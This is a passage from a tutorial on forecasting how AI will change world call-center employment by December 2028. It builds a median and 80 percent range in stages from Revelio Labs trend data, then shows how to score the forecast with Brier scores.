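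This is a trend claim, measured with figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The outcome is the percentage by which the first figure it publishes for the end of December 2028 is below its figure for December 2023. If the company has revised the 2023 figure by then, the revised one counts.

Specifying the population in a forecast matters as much as specifying the date, because a forecast that "call center jobs will decline" could be right about one country and wrong about another. In the Philippines, contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of almost 4 percent, according to the country's industry association (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by almost 4 percent between 2023 and the spring of 2026, from 2,859,000 to 2,753,000,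 according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

Revelio Labs has 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, which implies that the latest is for June 2026. By then the number of workers had fallen 5.3 percent from its peak two and a half years earlier. The forecast is for December 2028, another two and a half years later, so a straight line puts the number 10.6 percent below the peak.

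But the decline has been speeding up. The number of workers has been lower than a year earlier for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest. If the total decline grows with the square of the time since the peak, doubling the time quadruples it to 21.2 percent.

A forecaster might start with a median of 13 percent, meaning the result is as likely to be above 13 as below it. This is closer to the straight-line projection because few declines keep accelerating for five years. An 80 percent range, which should contain the result four times in five, might run from 9 to 20 percent.

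### Working through the stages

The trend already includes the effects of the chatbots that companies bought before mid-2026, so each adjustment should cover only what is likely to change after that date.

**Capability.** The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. If the number of issues stays the same, a company needs 1 ÷ 1.15 = 87 percent as many workers, a reduction of 13 percent. Systems that handle whole calls, rather than only assisting workers, could replace more people. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said they could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent. Executives often promise savings, but the systems are improving, so the median rises from 13 to 17 percent.

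Limited access was the main cause of delay in the pill's effects on single women, but it will probably cause little delay here because the large operators can already buy these systems. One of them, TP, aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting. The median therefore stays at 17.

A company that buys an AI system may use it badly, or for only a few kinds of call. It may also have promised its clients a certain number of human agents. These possibilities lower the median to 15.

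**Changed behavior.** When service gets cheaper and quicker, customers may ask for more of it. If workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour but customers bring 5 percent more issues, the company needs 9 percent fewer workers instead of 13 percent. The remaining calls may also take longer. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* that AI is taking over routine calls in South Africa and leaving people with the harder problems. The median falls to 13. The doctors who expected the pill to reduce births outside marriage did not account for changes in behavior.

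**Institutional response.** American politicians want to bring call center jobs home. A bill in Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would discourage companies from moving them abroad, and the Federal Communications Commission has proposed rules with the same aim. These measures could move jobs from Manila to Ohio without changing the world total, or they could reduce it, because American workers cost more and companies would have a stronger reason to automate. A recession before the end of 2028 could also bring several years of delayed cuts at once, if Goldman Sachs is right about when companies make them. The median rises to 14, and the top of the range rises more.

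### People who don't use it, and outcomes nobody mentions

A call center in Manila can lose work to AI without using any itself, if an overseas client buys a chatbot and ends the contract. A forecaster who looked only at call centers' own use of AI would miss these losses.

People who have never worked in a call center could also lose out. Revelio Labs describes the industry as one of the most reliable ways into office work in poorer countries. Older workers may keep their jobs while the next group of school leavers finds no vacancies. This has already begun in the United States, where customer service employment has fallen among the youngest workers but stayed stable or grown among older ones, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

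Looking for outcomes that nobody is discussing doesn't change the headcount forecast, but it suggests others, such as how companies will cut jobs. Between 30 and 45 percent of workers in American contact centers leave each year, according to Contact Center Pipeline. A company could shrink its staff by a tenth in a few months by not replacing people who leave. Someone who waits for mass layoffs may see none even if the industry shrinks a great deal.

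Forecasts should also cover the workers' next jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of those who move on go into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where the typical pay rise is 7 to 13 percent. About half take another job in sales, customer service or an office, and most of them earn less than before.

The change may also affect families, though this is only a guess. Entry-level office jobs have given many young women in poorer countries a steady income of their own. If there are fewer of these jobs, some women may marry earlier or live with their parents for longer. Age at marriage is the kind of outcome that the pill's forecasters overlooked, and many countries already record it in their official statistics.

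### The final range

After these steps the range runs from about 7 to 27 percent, which is probably too narrow. Forecasters have often been overconfident, and most errors about the size of the pill's American effects were underestimates, so the range should leave more room for a large decline. It should also allow for a recovery, because the Philippine industry's revised best-case target for 2028 implies that employment there will grow by about 4 percent a year. A range of 3 to 32 percent allows for both without moving the median.

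| Step | Median decline | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 13% | 9–20% |
| Capability | 17% | 10–26% |
| Access | 17% | 10–26% |
| Use | 15% | 8–25% |
| Changed behavior | 13% | 6–23% |
| Institutional response | 14% | 6–26% |
| Effects on people who don't use it | 15% | 7–27% |
| Outcomes nobody is discussing | 15% | 7–27% |
| Wider range | 15% | 3–32% |

The same forecast can be written as a set of probabilities, which are easier to score.

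| World headcount in December 2028 | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| At or above the 2023 peak | 4% |
| Less than 5% below | 10% |
| 5% to just under 10% below | 16% |
| 10% to just under 20% below | 38% |
| 20% to 30% below | 20% |
| More than 30% below | 12% |

The forecaster should review this forecast when the figures for December 2027 come out. A steady rise from 5.3 percent to 15 percent would reach about 11 percent by then. If the figure is below 6 or above 17, the forecaster should go back through the stages to find out which assumption failed. The forecaster should keep the old forecast alongside any new one, since otherwise people could improve their records by changing their minds late.

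### Scoring the forecast

The simplest check is whether the result falls between 3 and 32 percent, but measuring the forecaster's calibration would require many such forecasts.

A Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of a probability for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the question is whether world headcount will be at least 10 percent below the peak in December 2028. Adding the last three rows of the table gives a probability of 70 percent. The score is:

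Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. A forecast of 0.7 that headcount will have fallen by at least 10 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it has and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it hasn't.

| Forecaster | Probability of yes | Score if yes | Score if no |
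|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Someone almost certain | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Someone with no idea | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Someone who trusts the straight line | 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |

The score rewards people for stating what they really believe. If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 95 can expect about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every time.

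The last row of the table shows whether the extra steps improve on the straight line. The straight line gives a decline of 10.6 percent, so close to the 10 percent cutoff that someone relying on it should put the probability of a yes only a little above 50 percent. The full procedure beats the straight line by 0.09 to about 0.20 if the answer is yes, and loses to it by about 0.30 to 0.49 if the answer is no. A forecaster whose adjustments keep losing to the straight line over many questions should drop them and use the line.

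A good score wouldn't show that AI caused the decline. A recession could reduce headcount by 15 percent even if chatbots had stopped improving in 2026. Someone grading the mechanism would have to check the reasons given at each stage, for example whether customers asked for more help when it became cheaper, and whether employment fell most in the companies that used AI most.
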